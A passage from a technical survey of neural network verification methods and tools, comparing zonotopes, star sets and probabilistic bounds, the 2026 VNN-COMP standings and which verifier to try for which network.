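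Inequalities let a verifier enclose an unstable ReLU in a triangle, using h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line. The triangle has half the area of the strip between parallel lines. The verifier can also cut a set in two at z = 0 by adding one inequality to each half, whereas half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope. But the range of a neuron no longer follows from a simple sum, and finding it normally takes two linear programs, one for each end.

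### What precision costs on the two-neuron network

The input square is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and factors x₁ and x₂. The affine layer gives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, and both lie in [−2, 2]. The ReLU formula then has a = 0.5 and d = 1:

h₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and h₂ = 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5η₂

Adding them gives the score of class B:

B = x₁ + 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂

The centre is 1 and the generator entries add up to 2, so B lies in [−1, 3]. The negative part is an artefact, because a sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative.

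A star set with the triangle relaxation includes the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, which raise the lower bound to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because h₁ and h₂ can both still reach 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

The exact method cuts the star set at z₁ = 0 and then cuts both halves at z₂ = 0. The four pieces are the four cases solved by hand for Marabou, and together they give the true range, [0, 2].

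| Method | Range of B | Proves robustness for | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | c > 4 | Sums only |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | c > 3 | Sums only, one new factor per unstable neuron |
| Star set with triangles | [0, 3] | c > 3 | Linear programs |
| Exact star sets | [0, 2] | c > 2 | Linear programs on up to four sets |

For this robustness property, the triangles are no better than the zonotope, because only the upper end of the range matters. They would help with a property such as "B never falls below −0.5". In deeper networks both ends usually matter, because later layers add the outputs of some neurons and subtract those of others. Only the exact method proves robustness for c = 2.5, but the number of sets it propagates can double with every unstable neuron.

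### From AI2 to the current tools

AI2, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, was an early verifier based on abstract interpretation, and Koller and colleagues cite it for both intervals and zonotopes. DeepPoly, from 2019, gives each neuron an interval and one lower and one upper linear bound, and is closely related to CROWN. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, includes both zonotopes and DeepPoly. *CAISAR* (2022), a paper on a platform that combines several analysers, reports that PyRAT did better than ERAN's similar domains on sigmoid and tanh.

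It is unclear whether anyone still maintains ERAN, which didn't enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. DeepPoly is still in use, with separate implementations in PyRAT and MathWorks's AI Verification Library.

The current tools differ in practical ways as well as in the sets they use:

| Tool | Developer | Language | Hardware | Access | Main sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | CEA List, France | Python | CPU or GPU | Closed source, free for research and teaching | Boxes and several kinds of zonotope |
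| NNV | Vanderbilt University | MATLAB | CPU, with a GPU for its probabilistic mode | Open source, needs a MATLAB licence | Star sets |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Python | CPU and GPU | Open source | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Python | CPU | Public code, with Gurobi optional | Star sets and zonotopes |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | MATLAB | Mainly GPU | Public code, needs a MATLAB licence | Zonotopes |

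### PyRAT

PyRAT can run several abstract domains side by side and intersect their results. It always includes boxes, because they are fast to compute and give exact ranges for a single ReLU. In the two-neuron example, intersecting the box range [0, 4] with the zonotope range [−1, 3] gives [0, 3], the same range as the star set with triangles, without solving a linear program.

When PyRAT uses constrained zonotopes, it avoids linear-programming solvers because, according to Lemesle and colleagues, they become slow on large networks and their rounding errors can make a bound unsound. PyRAT instead uses Lagrange multipliers and tunes them by gradient ascent, much as β-CROWN does. For a lower bound on B, it can subtract λ(h₁ + h₂) for any λ ≥ 0. This never increases the result because neither output is negative. In the zonotope formula, λ = 0 gives a lower bound of −1, λ = 0.5 gives −0.5, and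 λ = 1 gives 0, the true minimum.

It also rewrites parts of the network that are awkward to enclose. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, can be built from the identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

An earlier conversion used three ReLUs for each such comparison. Using only one leaves fewer unstable neurons to approximate. Each unstable neuron adds a factor to the zonotope, and every later operation takes longer as the number of factors grows. PyRAT can therefore merge some factors, which loosens the enclosure but keeps it sound.

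On a CPU, PyRAT accounts for rounding errors by rounding every operation in the most pessimistic direction, so the computed range always contains the result of exact arithmetic. It can't control rounding on a GPU, so results computed there lack this guarantee. Users must therefore choose between the GPU's speed and the CPU's stronger guarantee, and on large image networks a CPU run may not finish in time. PyRAT's team chose a competition machine with a GPU in 2026, after using a CPU-only one in 2025.

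According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT supports fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, with activations that include ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and rounding down. It has also analysed networks that compute mostly with 8-bit integers. In a project with Airbus, this analysis led to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks only where PyRAT has verified them.

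Lemesle and colleagues measured how much each domain contributes on ACAS Xu and a CIFAR-100 network with 2.5 million parameters. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Method | ACAS Xu, solved of 186 | Total time | CIFAR-100, solved of 100 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 17 | 27 s | 12 | 100 s |
| Constrained zonotopes | 55 | 137 s | 20 | 262 s |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 178 | 3,377 s | – | – |
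| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 185 | 2,921 s | 20 | 8,216 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting neurons | 125 | 11,022 s | 44 | 6,277 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 36 | 18,184 s | All timed out | – |

The number of inputs largely decides which kind of splitting works. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and splitting them solved almost everything. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072, and splitting them added no proofs at all in more than two hours, while splitting neurons raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32. (The other 12 solved instances in each row are counterexamples.)

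More precise sets save time on some benchmarks but not on others. When PyRAT split inputs on ACAS Xu, it took less total time with constrained zonotopes than with plain ones, because the tighter bounds avoided many splits. On LinearizeNN, an easier benchmark with four inputs, it solved all 60 instances with either kind, but took 123 seconds with plain zonotopes and 192 with constrained ones.

Hybrid zonotopes represent a ReLU network exactly. They include factors that can only be −1 or 1, which select between the two cases of each neuron. The hard step is then solving a mixed-integer program. On a network with 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, hybrid zonotopes proved all four properties in 6 seconds, while the next fastest method took 95 seconds. On ACAS Xu, with 300 hidden neurons, they were the slowest method compared and solved fewer than a fifth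 of the instances.

### NNV and n2v

NNV offers three main ways to propagate star sets. The exact mode splits the set at every unstable neuron. The approximate mode keeps a single set by bounding each unstable neuron with a triangle. The relaxed mode also keeps a single set, but solves linear programs for only some of the neurons and uses faster estimates for the rest.

Tumlin and colleagues compared the modes on properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu, with 20 instances of each and a limit of 15 minutes per instance:

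| Mode | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 17 | 6 | 0 | 17 | 58 s and 84 s |
| Approximate | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0.7 s and 0.9 s |
| Relaxed (50%) | 2 | 4 | 34 | 0 | 0.3 s for both |

The approximate mode proved more instances than the exact mode, because the exact mode ran out of time on 17 of the 40. The exact mode's average times evidently exclude those runs, since including them would raise the averages above 350 seconds. The relaxed mode was about half a second faster per instance but proved almost none of them. But on a set of 50 reinforcement-learning instances, it solved 46, as many as the approximate mode, in a little over half the time.

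Larger radii also make star sets slower. On a small residual network for MNIST, NNV and MathWorks's library both proved all 25 test images robust at each of four radii. NNV's time rose from 6 seconds at radius 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255, while the library's DeepPoly method stayed at about 10 seconds. NNV probably slows down because each additional unstable neuron can require more linear programs.

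In the competition, NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries the relaxed mode, then a tighter approximation, and finally the exact mode, as time allows. If the exact mode finds a violation, it can return the whole region of counterexamples instead of a single one. For the two-neuron network with c = 1.5, that region covers 14% of the input square.

NNV supports fully connected, convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, and activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but it does not support attention, the central operation in transformers. Its developers have also adapted star sets to graphs and video, to changes in a network's weights and to fairness properties.

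The same group at Vanderbilt built n2v as a successor to NNV that doesn't depend on MATLAB. It works directly with PyTorch networks and solves linear programs in batches with HiGHS, a free solver. It first entered the competition in 2026 and was still behind NNV on many problems. On ACAS Xu it solved 118 of the 186 instances, while NNV solved 177. But on a benchmark with sheared MNIST digits, n2v solved all 72 instances and NNV solved 57.

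### What a probabilistic "unsat" means

When a network is too large for star sets, NNV can fall back on conformal inference, a statistical method that estimates a range from random samples. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Draw m inputs at random from the permitted set and run the network on each.
2. Give each output a score R that measures how far it lies from a prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest, R₍ℓ₎, as a threshold.

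For a new input drawn in the same way, the score will probably stay below the threshold. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee in two levels, where p is the share of inputs that may exceed the threshold:

Pr[ Pr[ R ≤ R₍ℓ₎ ] > 1 − p ] > 1 − F(1 − p; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. The inner probability, called coverage, is taken over the new input. The outer probability, called confidence, allows for an unlucky sample.

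Applying this directly to the outputs of a large network often produces a box too loose to be useful. NNV therefore trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and computes a star set that contains all the small network's outputs. It then uses conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, and enlarges the star set by that bound. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the final set is tighter.

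The small network can imitate the original poorly, though, and its star-set analysis runs out of memory when too many pixels can change. Hashemi and colleagues later replaced it with a "clipping block", which they build from the convex hull of sampled outputs and attach to the end of the original network. The block needs no training and allows changes to the whole image.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the version with a small imitating network on TinyYOLO, an object detector. They chose three of a benchmark's 72 properties at random and required 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. They used 9,230 random samples for each property, the smallest number at which the second-largest score gives that guarantee. NNV returned "unsat" for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each.

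These answers are not proofs, because the computed set may leave out some of the outputs. For example, the two-neuron network with c = 1.999 is not robust, since B reaches 2 at (1, 0), but the inputs it gets wrong fill only 0.025% of the square. A set with 99.9% coverage can omit the outputs for all of those inputs. If the verifier draws 9,230 inputs uniformly at random from the square, it will miss every violation about one time in ten.

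The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn from the chosen distribution. That may be enough for a user concerned about random sensor noise, if the distribution matches that noise. The guarantee offers little protection against an attacker, who deliberately searches for the rare bad inputs.

For a single yes-or-no property, random testing supports an equally strong statement. If 6,905 random inputs produce no violation, a tester can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs violate the property. But conformal inference produces a set, which NNV can check against several requirements or pass on to a later stage of analysis. It also covers all the outputs together, which matters for a network that labels every pixel of an image, because 1,000 separate guarantees of 99.9% may provide no guarantee for the whole image.

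NNV returns "unsat" both for proofs and for probabilistic results. Its competition entry includes the probabilistic mode, and the published scores don't separate the two, so NNV's "unsat" total may include answers that are not proofs.

### nnenum

nnenum can reach the precision of exact star sets but tries to avoid most of the splitting. It begins with cheap enclosures and moves to more precise ones only if they fail. Its levels include zonotopes and star sets, and Kaulen and colleagues report that its developers have also added bounds in the style of DeepPoly and CROWN. If no enclosure proves the property, nnenum splits the set at an unstable neuron and tries again on each part.

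A single zonotope is enough for the two-neuron network with c = 3.5. With c = 2.5, every enclosure of the whole square allows B to reach 3 or more, so nnenum has to split. Like α,β-CROWN, it can then finish with three cases instead of four.

The tool is complete for ReLU networks. It handles convolutions and the other linear layers that the standard ONNX software can run. In 2026 it gained partial support for residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. By default it uses GLPK, a free linear-programming solver.

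Its 2026 results were much better for proofs than for counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, without a GPU, it found all 139 proofs and 44 of the 47 counterexamples. On a set of 180 image-classification problems proposed by the CORA team, it found 21 proofs, only four fewer than α,β-CROWN. But it found one counterexample on that set, while α,β-CROWN found 127.

### CORA

CORA uses plain zonotopes because propagating them takes only matrix operations, which a GPU can perform for many sets at once. Koller and colleagues found that this shortened the longest run even on the small ACAS Xu networks, from 40 seconds on a CPU processing one set at a time to 7 seconds on a laptop GPU processing batches of 1,024.

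To make up for the looser enclosures, CORA repeatedly discards inputs it has already shown to be safe. Koller and colleagues presented this refinement at ICLR 2026. They describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube whose coordinates are the factors βᵢ. As CORA propagates the set through the network, the shadow changes, but the original factors still correspond to the same inputs. CORA can therefore translate a condition on the outputs into a condition on the inputs.

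In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, a violation requires

x₁ + 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ ≥ 2.5

The factors η₁ and η₂ can contribute at most 1 in total, so x₁ must be at least 0.5. CORA can discard the rest of the square and propagate the remaining part again. There z₁ and z₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new enclosure is

B = 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2η₁ + 0.2η₂ ≤ 2.4

This proves robustness without a split. Relaxed clipping in α,β-CROWN finds the same smaller box, although it starts from backward linear bounds.

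Koller and colleagues tested CORA with and without refinement:

| Measure | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | safeNLP, without | safeNLP, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest run | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Longest single round | 0.12 s | 0.30 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Instances solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Refinement makes each round slower but cuts the number of subproblems by 60% on ACAS Xu and 65% on safeNLP. It solved 90 more instances on safeNLP, 77 of them by finding counterexamples, but no more on ACAS Xu, where there was little room for improvement.

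CORA accepts any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including sigmoid and tanh, because it needs only a line that approximates the function and a bound on the error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA to language models. Outside the competition, engineers can use it to train robust networks and to analyse networks that control moving systems, such as a car keeping its distance.

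CORA also uses the zonotope to search for counterexamples. When a set overlaps the forbidden region, CORA picks the factor values for the point of the enclosure furthest inside that region and runs the network on the corresponding input. For c = 1.5 in the two-neuron example, this gives (1, 0) directly, where B is 2. On safeNLP, the method found 647 counterexamples within 50 rounds, while the fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 found 257. That attack takes only one step, so the comparison doesn't show how CORA's search would fare against PGD.

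## How the tools compared in the 2026 competition

Verifiers' results are hard to compare across papers, which use different networks, computers and time limits. The organisers of VNN-COMP remove most of these differences by running every tool on the same problems. According to its website, the event grew out of a 2019 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the first competition followed in 2020. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the seventh competition, held in Lisbon in July 2026. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues received tools from eight teams, one of which later withdrew. Marabou did not take part in either year.

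### Rules and scoring

In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. An extended track had six more benchmarks, with 245 instances. At least one participant, but fewer than half, had voted for each of these six. In one overview table, Ladner and colleagues label several regular benchmarks "extended", including the vision transformers, but they score all 24 in the regular track.

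Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and an A10G graphics card. The other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) ran on one with 64 cores and no graphics card.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct "sat" or "unsat" answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The organisers then compare its points on each benchmark with those of the best tool there:

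benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points) / (best tool's points)

A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the most a tool could reach in the regular track was 2,400.

The scoring gives every benchmark the same weight. The cersyve benchmark, which has 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems, counts as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080. Solving one more problem adds 8.3 points on cersyve and 0.09 on safeNLP.

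A verifier that wrongly guesses "unsat" is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Even if every wrong guess were penalized, guessing would still gain points on average as long as fewer than one in 16 guesses were wrong. A probabilistic "unsat" from NNV or a sampled one from SobolBox earns the same 10 points as a proof.

Speed affects scores only through the time limits, because the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers in 2025. They adjust the limits for each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 for ACT. A user with thousands of easy queries could spend more time starting the tool than solving problems, and the organisers are considering a mode that processes queries in batches.

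### The standings

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | "Unsat" | "Sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
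| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%, well ahead of PyRAT (79%) and NeuralSAT (78%). More than half of the 65-point gap between the top two comes from one benchmark, on traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck 22. No tool proved anything there.

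α,β-CROWN lost most of its missing points on the vision transformers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "unsat" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and so scored only 61.5. ACT's result looks doubtful, since on the CIFAR-100 benchmark it gave only 35 "unsat" answers to α,β-CROWN's 127. But the proposers had removed the transformer images with known adversarial examples, and no tool found a new one, so the organisers had no grounds for a penalty. Leaving ACT out would raise the scores of the top four tools without changing their order.

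Penalties did change the order lower in the ranking. NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP and SoundnessBench because the organisers counted 94 of its results as incorrect. If those results had earned zero points instead of −150 each, NeuralSAT would have finished with about 1,866 points, ahead of PyRAT.

The totals also depend heavily on how many benchmarks a tool can handle. Bright, a new branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. On those 11 it scored 1,000 points, slightly more than PyRAT (995) and NeuralSAT (948). Its team chose which benchmarks to enter, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Even so, its seventh-place finish is not a good reason to rule it out for networks of that kind.

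Six of the 13 tools had not competed in 2025: ACT, Agate, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. ACT compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network to check for errors in its own results. Agate is an early version of a tool by David Shriver, who also worked on DNNF. Agate combines the network and the property into one larger network, then runs an adversarial attack on it while computing interval bounds. A last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which led to 955 penalties and a score of zero.

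Only six tools scored in the extended track. α,β-CROWN earned the full 600 points, followed by Vibecheck with 574, PyRAT with 478, NNV with 271, n2v with 178 and CORA with 158. Four of the six benchmarks were available only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which probably kept some tools out.

### CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks test the standard robustness property on residual networks that sort photographs into 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Each benchmark has 200 instances, each with a 100-second time limit. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, left out images that plain CROWN could prove robust.

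| Tool | CIFAR-100, "unsat" | CIFAR-100, "sat" | TinyImageNet, "unsat" | TinyImageNet, "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | – | – |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 0 | 35 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

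CORA also entered both benchmarks and ACT entered TinyImageNet, but they timed out on every instance.

The tools differed far more in how many properties they proved than in how many counterexamples they found. On CIFAR-100, seven of the nine tools found between 31 and 33 counterexamples, while the number of proofs ("unsat" answers) ranged from 0 to 127. Someone who only wants adversarial examples for such a network could use almost any of these tools. NNV is an exception, probably because it searches for adversarial examples by sampling.

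SuperSimple proved nothing, partly because the α,β-CROWN team chose the images and had discarded easy cases using the same bounds that SuperSimple computes first. Its α-CROWN step, which tunes those bounds, added no proofs within the time limit on a machine without a graphics card. All the proofs in the table therefore come from tools that do more than SuperSimple, mostly by splitting problems into cases.

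### What a minimal tool can solve

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple to show what a non-expert could achieve with modest computing power, and to identify benchmarks that no longer separate good tools from basic ones.

SuperSimple solved 46% of all the regular instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples, which is 85% of α,β-CROWN's total and more than NeuralSAT, NNV or CORA found. But it gave only 27% as many "unsat" answers as α,β-CROWN did. Its results vary widely between benchmarks:

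| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Best result by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 823 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 160 |
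| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 8 | 66 |

MalBeWare is an easy benchmark. On CORA, even the best tools failed to solve 28 instances within the time limit, which averaged 30 seconds. Most CORA instances are either solvable by a basic tool or too hard for every tool, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes between tools of intermediate strength. On safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, so counterexamples are easy to find there, but the benchmark is still a fair test of a tool's ability to find proofs.

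A benchmark that isn't simple can also stop being useful. On LinearizeNN, SuperSimple solved a quarter of the instances, but nine other tools solved all of them. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so its score would not reflect further progress on them.

The remaining difficulty is mostly in ordinary robustness. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and 199 of them come from the seven benchmarks that check image classifiers against small changes to pixels, though those benchmarks contain only 27% of all instances. This is partly because image networks have thousands of inputs, and partly because the proposers of several of these benchmarks deliberately removed easy images.

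### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI model in ordinary language instead of writing the code by hand. Bak also develops nnenum, and he helps organise the competition, as do members of several other competing teams.

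Vibecheck combines most of the methods from the preceding sections. It uses bound propagation with tunable slopes, as α-CROWN does, along with zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. It also has a branch-and-bound solver that splits hard neurons and runs on graphics cards, which the team calls "maybe new". Published tools already used all the other methods, so Vibecheck's success owes more to combining known methods well than to a new idea.

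Vibecheck solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, which Bak introduced several years earlier, partly because it uses a graphics card and accepts a wider range of networks. Vibecheck, which two people built with a coding agent, finished ahead of every established verifier except α,β-CROWN.

Vibecheck may have done well because it suits the competition's problems in particular. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and their files are public, so a coding agent can repeatedly test new versions on them. But Vibecheck also did well on newer problems. On a 2026 benchmark of classifiers trained to be provable, it solved 33 of 60 instances, compared with 38 for α,β-CROWN and 20 for NeuralSAT. On the four benchmarks that came only in VNN-LIB 2.0, it solved 187 of 200. The teams could also see these problems before submitting their tools, so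 the results don't show how Vibecheck would do on a network its developers had never tried.

The competition provides good but incomplete evidence that Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI model, gives correct answers. It was one of five tools with no penalties, along with PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v. On the two benchmarks meant to expose wrong answers, it made no mistakes and solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances and 53 of the 60 in SoundnessBench. For most of its 1,947 "unsat" answers, however, the only check was that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

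### An independent comparison

Developers prepare their tools for VNN-COMP, but most users run a verifier with its default settings. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested eight complete verifiers that way on 79 networks from earlier research, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They set 100 robustness problems for each network at a radius of 0.012, about three brightness levels out of 255, with a limit of one hour per problem. Including further tests at eight other radii, the study used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time.

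The following results are for the ReLU networks without max-pooling layers. "β-CROWN" is an early version of α,β-CROWN.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, solved of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, solved of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
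| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

No verifier was best on every dataset. β-CROWN led on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it solved about 500 fewer problems than BaDNB, a branch-and-bound tool that came third in the 2021 competition. Rankings also varied with the perturbation radius. On MNIST, Marabou was far behind most other CPU tools at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones.

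Many failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the proof. BaDNB did poorly on MNIST mainly because it couldn't process many of the networks. Neurify expects inputs with two or four dimensions, and most of its MNIST failures came from networks whose inputs had three. β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped on many CIFAR-10 problems with errors that were mostly undefined. All the networks were in the ONNX format, which every one of these tools should accept in principle, but a user still needs to check first whether a tool can load a particular network.

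Because the tools fail on different problems, König and colleagues suggest running several side by side, which they call a portfolio. They divided the hour between two CPU tools and counted the problems that either one solved. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, while Neurify alone solved 915. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817, while VeriNet alone solved 1,799.

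These gains are small. Choosing the right tool for each dataset helps more. β-CROWN alone solved 4,075 of the 5,000 problems across both datasets. Using β-CROWN for MNIST and BaDNB for CIFAR-10 would have solved 4,579. Running all three GPU tools on every problem, with an hour for each tool, would have raised the total only to 4,672.

The study used two quantities to measure what each tool adds to a portfolio. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems that only it can solve. Its Shapley value is the number of problems it adds when it joins the portfolio, averaged over every order in which the tools could join one at a time. If two tools solve the same 100 problems and nothing else, each has a marginal contribution of 0, which wrongly suggests that neither is useful. Each has a Shapley value of 50, because it adds all 100 problems when it joins first and none when it joins second.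 On MNIST, β-CROWN solved the most problems and had the highest Shapley value, but its share of the marginal contributions rounds to zero because MN-BaB and BaDNB between them solved nearly everything it did.

The details of this ranking are out of date. Of the eight tools, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum competed in 2026, and both have changed since the ranking. The study also gave the CPU tools one core and 3 gigabytes of memory, far less than the competition provides. König (2025) adds in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree about a problem. The study treated such problems as "unsat" because some of the tools don't return counterexamples by default, so a few of the counted successes may be errors.

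The case for a portfolio looks weaker in the 2026 competition. Another tool solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only two of the 24 regular benchmarks. Vibecheck solved one more on TinyImageNet, and ACT solved more on the vision transformers, though its answers there are doubtful. But totals don't show which instances each tool solved. König and colleagues found that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN had similar results on fully connected networks but solved many different instances.

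### Tuned entries and ordinary users

Competition entries are tuned for each benchmark, so they have an advantage over the same tools in the hands of an ordinary user. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately from its main version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. NNV's developers also adapt their approach to each benchmark. König and colleagues point out that most verifiers have dozens of settings, and that adjusting them takes expertise and computing time that a user may not have.

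The order of the tools might also change without tuning. NeuralSAT runs without tuning, so its fourth place may be a better guide to what a new user can expect than the places of tools with special settings. Nobody has measured how much tuning affected the 2026 scores. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include "the reduction of tool tuning" and benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

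The most reliable test is to run two or three tools, with default settings, on the network in question. The organisers have made this easier by publishing their evaluation platform, which runs tools and benchmarks on a local server as in the competition.

### Choosing a tool

The table below suggests where to start, without taking into account ACT's result on the vision transformers. The licence column shows the licences needed for other software that a tool relies on, except in PyRAT's row, where it shows the licence for PyRAT itself. The Vibecheck team's description mentions the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but the organisers' summary lists no outside licence for Vibecheck.

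| Network and property | Try first | Result in 2026 | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or residual image classifier, local robustness | α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck | 160 and 158 of 200 on CIFAR-100 | GPU | Gurobi for some problems |
| The same, with no time for tuning | NeuralSAT | 137 of 200 on CIFAR-100 | GPU | Gurobi |
| Vision transformer, local robustness | α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck | 123 and 111 of 200 | GPU | Gurobi for some problems |
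| Small ReLU network with few inputs, safety property | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT or Vibecheck | All 186 on ACAS Xu | GPU | PyRAT is closed source, free for research |
| The same, without a GPU or paid software | nnenum | 183 of 186 on ACAS Xu, with one penalty | CPU | None needed |
| Fully connected network with sigmoid activations, without paid software | n2v | All 72 on distribution shift | CPU and GPU | None needed |
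| Property that needs VNN-LIB 2.0 | α,β-CROWN | All 200 on the four benchmarks only in that format | GPU | Gurobi for some problems |
| Proof that must allow for rounding errors | PyRAT | Not scored separately | CPU | Closed source, free for research |
| Network too large for a proof, random noise | NNV in probabilistic mode | Not scored separately | CPU and GPU | MATLAB |
| Any supported network, quick first check | SuperSimple | 1,551 of 3,373 overall | CPU or GPU | None needed |

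## Image classifiers trained to be provable

Most of the competition problems that current verifiers fail to solve involve image classifiers. One remedy is to improve the verifier's search. Another is certified training, which adjusts the network's weights so that fairly simple bounds are tight enough to prove the network robust on many images.

### Robust networks that resist proof

Ordinary training rewards correct answers but does not optimize the verifier's bounds, so the resulting network usually has many unstable neurons within each ball. These neurons loosen the bounds and lengthen the search.

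Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that this made fully connected networks for digits, small photographs and traffic signs significantly more robust, but that verifying them generally took more computation.

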